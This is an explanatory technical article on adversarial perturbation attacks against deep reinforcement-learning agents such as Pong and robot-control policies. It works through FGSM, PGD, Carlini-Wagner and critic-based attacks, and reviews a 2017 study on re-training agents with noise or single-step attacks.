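# Iterative adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning agents re-trained on noise or single-step attacks

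## How perturbed observations mislead an agent, and the 2017 re-training experiment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that very small, specially computed changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Early in 2017, two research groups showed that the same kind of change makes a game-playing agent lose.

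In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, one of those groups, Kos and Song (2017), also tried two remedies that need little computation. They continued training the agent while perturbing its input with either random noise or a one-step attack, and the agent became harder to fool with the one-step attack. They did not try an iterative attack, which refines a perturbation over many steps and usually does more damage.

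### Policy, observation and return

The running example is Pong, one of the Atari 2600 games that researchers use as test environments. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and receives a reward of +1 when the opponent misses and −1 when the agent misses. The game ends when either side reaches 21 points, so the *return*, the total reward over an episode, ranges from −21 to +21.

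The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, which in Pong means the positions of the paddles and ball and the ball's direction. The agent receives an *observation*, which in Pong is the picture on the screen. State and observation differ even without an attacker, since a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving. A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps the observation $x$ to a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ for each action $a$. Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three distinct effects (up, down, nothing).

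Two further functions describe how well things are going. The value function $V$ is the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards, and $Q$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The gap $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return the agent loses by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$. In Pong, this loss is close to zero while the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, but it can be most of a point just before the ball arrives.

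Training algorithms differ in which of these functions they learn. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q$ for every action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), the algorithm in Kos and Song's experiment, learns a policy $\pi(a \mid x)$, from which it samples actions, and an estimate of $V$.

### What the attacker may change

At each step the environment produces an observation $x_t$, which the attacker replaces with $x_t + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the perturbation. The policy picks an action from the altered observation, but the game continues from its true state, which the attacker does not change directly. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a perturbed observation can affect the rest of the episode only if it changes the action at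 that step. For example, the attack has no effect if the paddle would have moved up anyway, but if the perturbation makes it move down instead, the paddle is in the wrong place in the next true state.

A classifier fails whenever it assigns a wrong label, but an agent can take a wrong action while the ball is at the far end of the court and lose nothing. An agent also takes many actions per game, and a few bad ones at critical moments lose points. The success of an attack on a policy should therefore be measured by how far the return falls, because the number of changed actions alone does not show how much those changes mattered.

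Without any limit an attacker could simply black out the screen, so researchers set a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. The usual limit is on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single input value:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The $\ell_\infty$ limit allows every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm, $\|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \eta_i^2}$, is Euclidean length, and a limit on it lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library of attacks and defences for agents, applies the $\ell_\infty$ limit to policies with discrete actions and the $\ell_2$ limit to policies with continuous ones.

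Perturbation limits in different norms are not directly comparable. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the second of the two early studies, put them on a common scale. For an input with $d$ values, it matched an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ and an $\ell_1$ limit (on the sum of all the changes) of $\varepsilon d$. Its networks took four 84×84 frames at once, or 28,224 values. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and brightness running from 0 to 1, the $\ell_2$ limit is 0.168 and the $\ell_1$ limit is about 28, enough to turn about 28 values from black to white.

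An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so rounding to that format removes the perturbation. An attacker limited to this $\varepsilon$ has to change the network's input after any such rounding. This is a strong assumption about access, and it excludes someone who can only stick tape on a screen.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the policy's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights but can train a substitute policy on the same game and compute perturbations against it, which may also work against the target.

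### The fast gradient sign method on a policy

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers in 2014. They started from a linear function, $g(x) = w^\top x$. If an attacker may change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in $g$ comes from changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The attacker can compute this change without a search, and it raises $g$ by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

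Tiny changes can matter because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose each of the 1,764 pixels in a 42×42 picture has a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 in the score that separates "up" from "down". With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the aligned perturbation shifts that score by 0.001 × 1,764 × 0.5, or 0.88, which multiplies the odds of one action against the other by about 2.4. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. Their typical effect grows with the square root of the number of pixels and is only 0.001 × 42 × 0.5, or 0.02. In a linear model of this size, the aligned perturbation can therefore be up to 42 times as effective as a random one of equal magnitude.

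A neural network is not linear, but FGSM treats it as if it were in the neighbourhood of the current input. For a network with weights $\theta$ and a loss $J$ that measures how wrong the output is,

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A single-step attack computes the whole perturbation from one gradient. If the network is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, the best direction may change along the way, so an attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes could find a stronger perturbation.

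The formula needs a target $y$. For a classifier that is the correct label. No such label exists for a Pong frame, because nobody has written down the right action for each picture. Huang and colleagues and Kos and Song solved this in the same way: they assumed that the trained policy already plays well, and used its own preferred action $a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid x)$ as the label. The cross-entropy loss then reduces to

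$$J = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$$

and raising it makes the action that the agent would have taken less likely. The convention has lasted. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, still describes the attack in these terms.

Attacking a DQN this way requires an extra step. Its policy changes only when a different action gets the highest $Q$ estimate, so the policy's gradient is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to turn the $Q$ estimates into probabilities, but only to compute the perturbation. The agent under attack still picked the action with the highest estimate.

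Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had recommended the same substitution for image classifiers, where true labels do exist, to avoid a side effect of training on FGSM examples. A perturbation built from the true label is so regular that a network can learn to recover the label from it, and accuracy on attacked images then rises above accuracy on clean ones. Using the predicted label instead removed the effect.

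The preferred-action loss is only a proxy for an attacker's goal, because it does not account for reward or future steps. FGSM perturbs the observation just as strongly when the ball is far away as when a point is at stake. It also does not control which action replaces the preferred one, so in Pong the agent may switch from one "up" button to the other and play on unharmed. Against a poor policy, the attack could even help by steering the agent away from its mistakes.

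### Attacks on agents without re-training

To measure how much damage this does, Huang and colleagues trained agents for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO). For each game and algorithm, they kept up to three of the best policies, attacked every frame, and averaged the return over ten episodes. In many cases an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

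At equal $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_1$ version did the most harm because it concentrates the whole budget on a few pixels. In one Pong frame, the best $\ell_1$ perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. A person can easily spot the fake ball, so the budget alone does not determine whether a perturbation is visible.

Their black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones, and the damage shrank as the attacker knew less. Perturbations computed against a policy trained with the same algorithm from a different random initialisation did more damage than those computed against a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even the weaker perturbations significantly reduced the return in most games, especially at larger $\varepsilon$. The attacker needs a substitute policy, and each policy in the study took up to two days to train on a rented cloud machine.

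Huang and colleagues left defences to future work and suggested training on perturbed examples as one possibility. Kos and Song, who submitted to the same conference workshop, had already tried it. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) credits both papers with bringing FGSM to reinforcement learning at the same time.

### Re-training on noise and on FGSM

Kos and Song used one algorithm, A3C, and one game, Pong. The agent's input was game frames cropped, scaled to 42×42 pixels and converted to grayscale. They first trained the agent without perturbations until it earned the maximum reward for several episodes, then used this baseline agent as the starting point for all their other experiments.

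The 2017 experiment first compared noise with FGSM on the baseline agent, perturbing every frame. The noise value for each pixel came from a uniform distribution between 0 and $\beta$. The agent played about as well as before at $\beta$ of 0.02 and below, but its performance fell severely at 0.05 and above. The paper shows FGSM results at $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and 0.005, and reports that the attack succeeded at far lower levels than noise did.

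The paper's introduction calls adversarial examples an order of magnitude more effective than noise, while the results section says "orders of magnitude". The tested settings support the introduction's wording. Noise at 0.05 is ten times FGSM at 0.005 and fifty times FGSM at 0.001, and no tested pair of harmful settings differs by a factor of 100. The two scales also measure different things. FGSM moves essentially every pixel up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, whereas this noise only brightens the picture, by $\beta/2$ on average, so part of what the agent had to cope with was an overall change in brightness.

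For the re-training experiment they took the baseline agent and continued its training with noise or FGSM perturbations on every frame. Once it played well again under the disturbance, they froze its weights and tested it against FGSM. The published curves cover six pairings:

| Disturbance during re-training | FGSM $\varepsilon$ in the test |
|---|---|
| Noise, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Noise, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.005 |
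| Noise, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 | 0.005 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon$ = 0.005 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon$ = 0.005 | 0.001 |

After re-training on either noise or FGSM, the agent withstood certain levels of FGSM that had defeated it before, if the disturbance during re-training was strong enough. Noise helped even though re-training on it exposed the agent to no computed perturbations. Kos and Song thought that re-training on FGSM "may be more effective" than re-training on noise, and they called the results preliminary.

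They were more surprised that the resilience carried over to other magnitudes. An agent re-trained on FGSM at 0.001 held up at 0.005, and re-training at 0.005 helped at both 0.01 and 0.001. Kurakin and colleagues, by contrast, had found that image classifiers trained on a fixed $\varepsilon$ became robust only to that value, and they advised drawing a new random $\varepsilon$ for each training example. The difference may come from how robustness is measured, since every misclassified image lowers accuracy, while a Pong agent can take a fair number of wrong actions and still win the point. One small experiment on one game is not enough to settle the question, and newer work finds that the choice of magnitude does matter for agents. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) adapted the strength of the perturbation to the agent's situation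 and got policies that were robust over a wider range of magnitudes than those trained at a fixed strength.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Kos and Song published curves without a table of returns, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with later results. They do not say how many separately trained agents the curves represent, which matters because runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies. They also describe no control agent that received the same amount of extra training in the unperturbed game, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the perturbations. These omissions do not make the result wrong. Later in 2017, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* built on the same attack methods but perturbed each training observation only with a certain probability.

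### The action maps

If re-training had made the network less sensitive to its input, nearby pictures should have led to the same action more often than before. Kos and Song checked for this by mapping the policy's actions around one Pong frame $x$. They varied the frame along two directions in the space of all pictures, the direction $d_1$ of the FGSM perturbation and a random direction $d_2$ at right angles to it. Because an A3C policy draws its actions at random, they sampled seven actions at each grid point $x + u d_1 + v d_2$ and coloured the point by the most frequent one.

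The baseline agent's map was fragmented, with small changes to the image leading to different actions. The maps looked, if anything, more fragmented after re-training on either noise ($\beta$ = 0.1) or FGSM ($\varepsilon$ = 0.005). Merging the duplicate buttons, so that only "up", "down" and "nothing" remained, did not remove the fragmentation.

If the maps' two directions are "normalized" in the usual sense, to unit Euclidean length, an FGSM perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ on a 42×42 frame lies 0.042 from the centre. The maps extend to about 0.08, or an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.002 along the attack direction. The agent re-trained at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ had therefore been trained on perturbations well beyond the edge of the map, but it still changed its action repeatedly inside it.

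This seems at odds with the improved returns. The re-trained agent lost less to FGSM, yet inputs that change its action appear to lie close by in many directions, and an attack that searches before choosing a perturbation might well find them. The maps are weak evidence for that, though, because they show a single frame and only two directions out of 1,764. Each point on the maps also shows the most frequent action in only seven samples. Where the policy gives two actions nearly equal probability, that action can change from point to point by chance, so the map looks like a patchwork even if the probabilities barely change. A changed action also doesn't necessarily lose the agent a point.

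### What the 2017 paper said about slower attacks

Kos and Song acknowledged that the re-trained agent "may still be vulnerable to other attack methods such as optimization ...", but wrote that those methods are "much slower to perform", especially against an agent. They used "optimization-based" to mean methods that search for a perturbation, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's output. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps within the perturbation budget, belongs to the same group.

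The remark makes two claims that need different evidence. *Continued vulnerability* means that a search can still find perturbations, within the same budget, that ruin the re-trained agent's play. *Protection by slowness* means that the search takes so long that the game has moved on before it finishes. Either could be true without the other. A re-trained agent might be robust even to slow attacks, in which case their speed would not matter, or it might be vulnerable to attacks that are fast enough to finish in time.

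Kos and Song tested neither claim. They computed perturbations only with FGSM and reported no running times. To test whether the re-trained network was still vulnerable, they would have had to run an iterative attack on it at the same $\varepsilon$ and record the return. They would also have had to time that attack on stated hardware and compare the result with the interval between the agent's decisions, to test whether the attack's slowness protects the agent.

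They had grounds for both. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that image classifiers trained on one-step attacks remained vulnerable to iterative ones. Kos and Song also had recent experience with the speed of iterative attacks. In *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017), they and Fischer attacked networks that compress and reconstruct images, running 1,000 optimisation steps per attack on handwritten digits. Depending on the attack and the image set, 1,000 adversarial examples took between 236 and 895 seconds, or roughly 0.24 to 0.9 seconds each. A game that requires several decisions a second leaves less time than that. However, those networks were not policies, and the 1,000 steps were chosen to get good results, without a time limit.

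The idea that an attack's slowness protects the agent also assumes that the attacker must compute a new perturbation for every frame. Kos and Song's own experiments give reason to doubt this. An FGSM perturbation recomputed only every tenth frame and reused in between did as much damage as one computed for every frame.

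## How iterative attacks search for a perturbation

FGSM computes one perturbation per observation. If that perturbation fails against a re-trained agent, others within the same budget may still change the agent's action. An iterative attack searches for them by making a small change, computing the gradient again at the new point, and repeating.

### The maximisation problem behind FGSM

Against a policy that gives probabilities over actions, such as A3C's, both FGSM and its iterative relatives try to solve

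$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\eta), \qquad J(x') = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x')$$

where $a^*$ is again the agent's preferred action at the clean observation $x$. For a Q-network, a softmax first turns the estimates into probabilities:

$$J_Q(x') = -\log \frac{e^{Q(x',a^*)/T}}{\sum_a e^{Q(x',a)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the softmax favours the highest estimate. The attacker keeps $a^*$ fixed during the search. If the attacker recomputed it after the agent's action changed, the next step would push the agent away from its new action, possibly back to the old one.

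FGSM solves this problem exactly if $J$ is linear over the whole budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a study of image classifiers, describes FGSM as a one-step scheme for the maximisation and projected gradient descent (PGD) as its more powerful multi-step variant. PGD repeats the update

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x^k)\big)\Big)$$

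with a step size $\alpha$ that is usually much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ finds every input value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original and returns it to the edge of the permitted range. Despite the word "descent", the attacker climbs the loss here, which amounts to descending its negative.

### A worked example

Suppose that only two input values matter. Write their changes as fractions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Let the loss be

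$$L = u_1 + 0.5\,u_2 - 1.5\,u_1 u_2$$

and let the agent switch to another action when $L$ exceeds 1. The two components of the gradient are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_1} = 1 - 1.5\,u_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_2} = 0.5 - 1.5\,u_1$$

At the clean observation, (0, 0), both partial derivatives of the loss are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget, to (1, 1). There $L = 1 + 0.5 - 1.5 = 0$, the same loss as with no attack. Either change alone would have raised the loss, but the product term cancels the gain when both values rise together.

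PGD with steps of 0.25 begins in the same direction:

| Step | $(u_1, u_2)$ | $L$ | Gradient signs at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | +, + |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.28 | +, + |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.38 | +, − |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.59 | +, − |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | +, − |
| 5 | (1, −0.25) | 1.25 | +, − |
| 6 | (1, −0.5) | 1.50 | +, − |
| 7 | (1, −0.75) | 1.75 | +, − |
| 8 | (1, −1) | 2.00 | +, − |

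Once $u_1$ has passed one third, raising $u_2$ lowers the loss, so at step 2 PGD switches from raising $u_2$ to lowering it. At step 5 the update would take $u_1$ to 1.25, but the projection returns it to 1, and the action flips. At step 8 the search reaches the corner (1, −1), where the loss is highest. Further steps change nothing because both gradient signs point out of the permitted square.

A smaller FGSM step would not have worked either, because the loss along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) peaks halfway, at 0.375. FGSM would therefore never change this agent's action at this budget or any smaller one, even though a perturbation within this budget reaches twice the loss needed to change it.

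### Starting point, step size and restarts

The outcome of the search depends on where it starts. In the example, the corner (−1, 1) is also a local maximum, but the loss there is exactly 1, just short of a flip. A search that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) and follows the same rule ends in that corner. The usual remedy is to run PGD several times from random points within the budget and keep the best result.

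*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) explains that such restarts help because neural networks are not convex, so a single search can get stuck in a local optimum. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against classifiers trained for robustness. That paper's attack draws each new starting point at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far. If policies behave like classifiers in this respect, a single run from the clean observation is a weaker test of a re-trained network than of an ordinary one.

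The step size matters as much as the number of steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacked Q-networks with $K$ steps of size $\varepsilon/K$. These steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so the attacker needs no projection. But an input value that first moves the wrong way cannot reach the opposite edge. In the example, four such steps end at (1, 0), where the loss is 1 and the action stays the same. Ten steps of 0.1 end at (1, −0.2), with a loss of 1.2. However many steps the attacker uses, the loss never rises above about 1.33, whereas the loss in the corner is 2.

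Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more generous settings for their attacks on simulated vehicles in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and steps of 2/255, an input value needs 13 steps to reach one edge of the permitted range and another 26 to cross to the other. Their searches ran for 50 or 100 steps, which is enough to do both. Two attacks with the same number of steps can therefore search very different parts of the permitted set.

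Several variants change how the search moves. Momentum carries part of the previous direction into the next step, which smooths out reversals caused by small irregularities. A Nesterov version computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to take the search. Korkmaz (2024) applied this version to Atari policies in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

None of these choices guarantees that the search finds the worst perturbation, so a search can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. To rule out a changed action, Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation. This technique replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds and computes a limit on how much any perturbation within the budget can change the network's output.

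### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem around in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). PGD takes a budget and maximises the loss within it, whereas their attack demands a different output and minimises the size of the perturbation. In its $\ell_2$ form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{w}\ \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

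The function tanh keeps every pixel of $x'$ between 0 and 1 for any $w$, so the attacker can run an ordinary optimiser on $w$ without clipping. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* notes that clipping can interfere with some gradient methods.

The term $f$ measures how far the attack is from success. For a Q-network it can be the lead of the original action over its best rival, and for a stochastic policy the same lead in log-probabilities:

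$$f_Q(x') = \max\Big(Q(x',a^*) - \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(x',a),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$$f_\pi(x') = \max\Big(\log \pi(a^* \mid x') - \max_{a \ne a^*} \log \pi(a \mid x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

These versions are untargeted, so the attack succeeds if the agent switches to any other action. In Carlini and Wagner's own formula, the attacker chooses a target class $t$, and the attack succeeds only if the network scores $t$ highest. One weakness of the preferred-action loss is that it leaves the replacement action to chance. An attacker could avoid this by targeting the action with the lowest $Q$ estimate.

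The margin $\kappa$ is how far the new action's score must exceed the old one's. Carlini and Wagner set it to 0, which is enough for a classifier that reports only its top class. That is too small for an A3C agent, which samples its actions, because the search can stop when the old action is still as likely as the new one. With $\kappa = 2$, the new action must be about 7.4 times as likely as the old one. For a Q-network, the margin is in units of return, so its meaning depends on how the game awards points. Korkmaz set $\kappa$ to 10 in her experiments on Atari policies trained with double DQN.

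The weight $c$ balances size against success, and the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. If $c$ is too small, the minimum leaves the observation almost unchanged. In the two-coordinate example, let $f$ be the remaining distance to the threshold, $\max(1 - L, 0)$. At $c = 0.5$ the minimum is at (0.24, 0.04), where the loss is 0.24. At $c = 1$ it is at (0.71, −0.29), where the loss is 0.88, still below the threshold of 1. From about $c = 1.03$ upwards, the minimum is at (0.77, −0.34), the nearest point where the loss reaches 1, and the slightest margin beyond the threshold then flips the action.

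*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library, defines the goal as finding the smallest $c$ at which the optimised perturbation succeeds. The attacker finds this value by binary search, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. Each trial value requires a new optimisation of many steps, which slows the attack. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a second library, describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others, and notes that fixing $c$ speeds it up.

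The gap that $f$ measures is close to what PGD maximises on a Q-network. Korkmaz shows that for small $T$

$$J_Q(x') \approx \frac{\max_a Q(x',a) - Q(x',a^*)}{T}$$

Until another action scores higher than $a^*$, the right-hand side stays at zero as $x'$ changes. Until then, PGD's gradient comes entirely from the small probabilities that the softmax assigns to the other actions. The Carlini-Wagner term uses the estimates directly, so its gradient remains usable even when the network strongly prefers one action.

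*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* restates the attack for agents as the search for the smallest perturbation that changes the action with the highest $Q$ estimate, and also requires every input value to change by less than 1/255. The perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length may not be the one that keeps the largest change to any coordinate smallest. In the example, the shortest successful perturbation changes one coordinate by 0.77. If the attacker could change each coordinate by at most 0.7, that perturbation would exceed the limit, but (0.7, −0.7) would stay within it and still flip the action, with a loss of about 1.09. A minimum-distance attack that checks the $\ell_\infty$ limit only at the end can therefore fail where PGD succeeds.

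Korkmaz also tested two attacks related to the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation and moves the input to the nearest boundary between outputs. The elastic-net attack adds a penalty on the total size of all changes, which favours perturbations concentrated on fewer pixels.

### Changed actions and lost return

All of these searches aim at a different action, while the attacker of an agent wants a lower return. An identity known as the performance difference lemma connects the two. If $\pi$ is the policy without an attack, the discounted return that the attack costs is

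$$V^\pi(s_0) - V^{\text{attacked}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the expectation covers episodes played under attack. Every action contributes its own gap between $V$ and $Q$, so an attacker can change the action on hundreds of frames and gain nothing if the gap is close to zero on all of them.

The states $s_t$ in the lemma are those that the attacked agent visits, so an action that does little harm now may still lead to states where later mistakes do serious harm. An attack on one observation at a time leaves this effect out, and only an attacker who plans ahead can exploit it. Most of the objectives below treat each observation separately, and they differ in how they account for this omission. The exception is AGMR, a 2025 attack trained on whole episodes.

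### Lowering a critic's value

The most direct approach is to search for the perturbation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest $Q$. For policies with continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the attacker can follow the gradient of a critic, a network trained to estimate $Q$. For a policy over a few discrete actions, the attacker can instead follow the gradient of the expected value $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x+\eta)\,Q(s,a)$.

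Pattanaik and colleagues had proposed a critic attack with several gradient steps in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues found an error in its formula. The original attack followed the gradient of $Q(x^k, \pi(x^k))$, with the perturbed observation in both places. The corrected update is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^k}\, Q(x^0, \pi(x^k))\big)\Big)$$

where $x^0$ is the clean observation. The difference is clear from the chain rule:

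$$\nabla_x Q(x,\pi(x)) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}$$

The first term on the right pushes towards observations that look like bad situations. In Pong, a picture in which the ball has already passed the paddle has a low value whatever the agent does. But showing the agent that picture does not move the real ball, and the agent's response may be harmless in the true state. The corrected formula keeps only the second term, which is the perturbation's effect through the action. The original method did use the right criterion later, to choose among points sampled along the gradient's direction, but that direction was wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected form was more successful.

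The same confusion arises with agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns $V$ but not $Q$. Some attackers search for an observation with a low $V$, which yields one that resembles a bad situation rather than one that leads the agent to take a bad action. Zhang and colleagues found that this attack typically works poorly.

Even a correctly written critic attack depends on the quality of the critic. The agent doesn't use its critic when it plays, and training adjusts the critic only on the actions that the agent took. Its estimates for the unusual actions that an attack provokes may therefore be wrong, or so erratic that their gradient gives no useful direction. A failed attack could then reflect a bad critic rather than a robust policy.

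### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues designed the Robust Sarsa attack to remove this dependence. The attacker freezes the policy, lets the agent play, and trains a new critic on the recorded sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action, the five items that give the Sarsa algorithm its name. The new critic minimises

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big(Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

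The first sum makes the estimates consistent from one step to the next. The second penalises the critic if its value changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Here $B(a_i)$ is a small neighbourhood of the recorded action, for instance ±0.05 for actions scaled to between 0 and 1. "Robust" in the name refers to this smoothness of the critic, not to the robustness of the agent.

The attacker then uses the trained critic in the corrected update above. Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of $\lambda$ for each agent and kept the critic that caused the most damage. Smoothing made the attack stronger in most of their comparisons. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an ordinarily trained PPO agent averaged 2,757 points under an attack with an unsmoothed critic and 779 with a smoothed one. On the simulated Humanoid, however, the unsmoothed critic did more harm to the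 ordinarily trained agent.

### Maximal action difference

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, also by Zhang and colleagues, needs no critic. The attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the distribution over actions the most, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x+\eta)\big)$$

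The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Many continuous-control policies draw their actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the random spread. The objective then becomes, up to a factor of one half,

$$\big(\mu(x) - \mu(x+\eta)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(x) - \mu(x+\eta)\big)$$

A shift in the mean counts for more where the policy's own spread is small.

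A gradient-based MAD attack cannot start from the clean observation, because the gradient there is zero. At $\eta = 0$ the two distributions coincide, so the divergence is at its minimum. With a single action value, the derivative is $2\,(\mu(x+\eta) - \mu(x))\,\mu'(x+\eta)$, and the first factor is zero at $\eta = 0$ however sensitive the policy is. Starting there, an FGSM step on this objective would leave the observation unchanged, and so would any number of PGD steps.

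The attacker therefore needs randomness to leave that point. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient at every step. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the first step uses only the sign of the noise, so it moves each input value up or down at random. After that step, the gradient is generally no longer zero, and the attacker can follow it.

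Zhang and colleagues motivate MAD with a bound on the damage that any attack within the budget can do:

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - V^{\text{attacked}}(s)\big] \le C \max_{s,\,\eta} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\pi(\cdot \mid x+\eta)\big), \qquad C = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. If no perturbation changes the action probabilities much, no attack can lower the return much. However, a large change in these probabilities need not lower the return much, and the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $C$ is about 19,800, while two discounted returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation distance stays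 below about 0.01.

A large change in action can do little harm to an agent. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the ordinarily trained PPO agent averaged 4,620 points without an attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa, with both attacks at the same budget. But on the Humanoid, MAD did nearly as much harm as Robust Sarsa. How much harm an attacker does by maximizing the change in action therefore depends on the task, and an attacker without a critic cannot know this in advance. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two objectives in a weighted sum, tried several weights, and reported the lowest return.

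### Objectives proposed in 2025

Duan and colleagues also favour attacking the whole action distribution. They criticise versions of PGD that draw one action from the policy at the clean observation and another at the perturbed one, then maximise the squared difference between them. When the action is a single number, the sign of that gradient depends on which draw is larger. While the perturbation has shifted the policy's mean by less than the policy's random spread, the direction of each step depends largely on chance, so successive steps can undo each other.

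Their results are consistent with this. On all three driving tasks, 50 steps of such a PGD attack did less damage to an undefended agent than one step of FGSM. Extra steps don't help if the objective is too noisy to give them a consistent direction.

Their replacement, distribution-aware PGD (DAPGD), maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid x')\,\pi(a \mid x)}\; da$$

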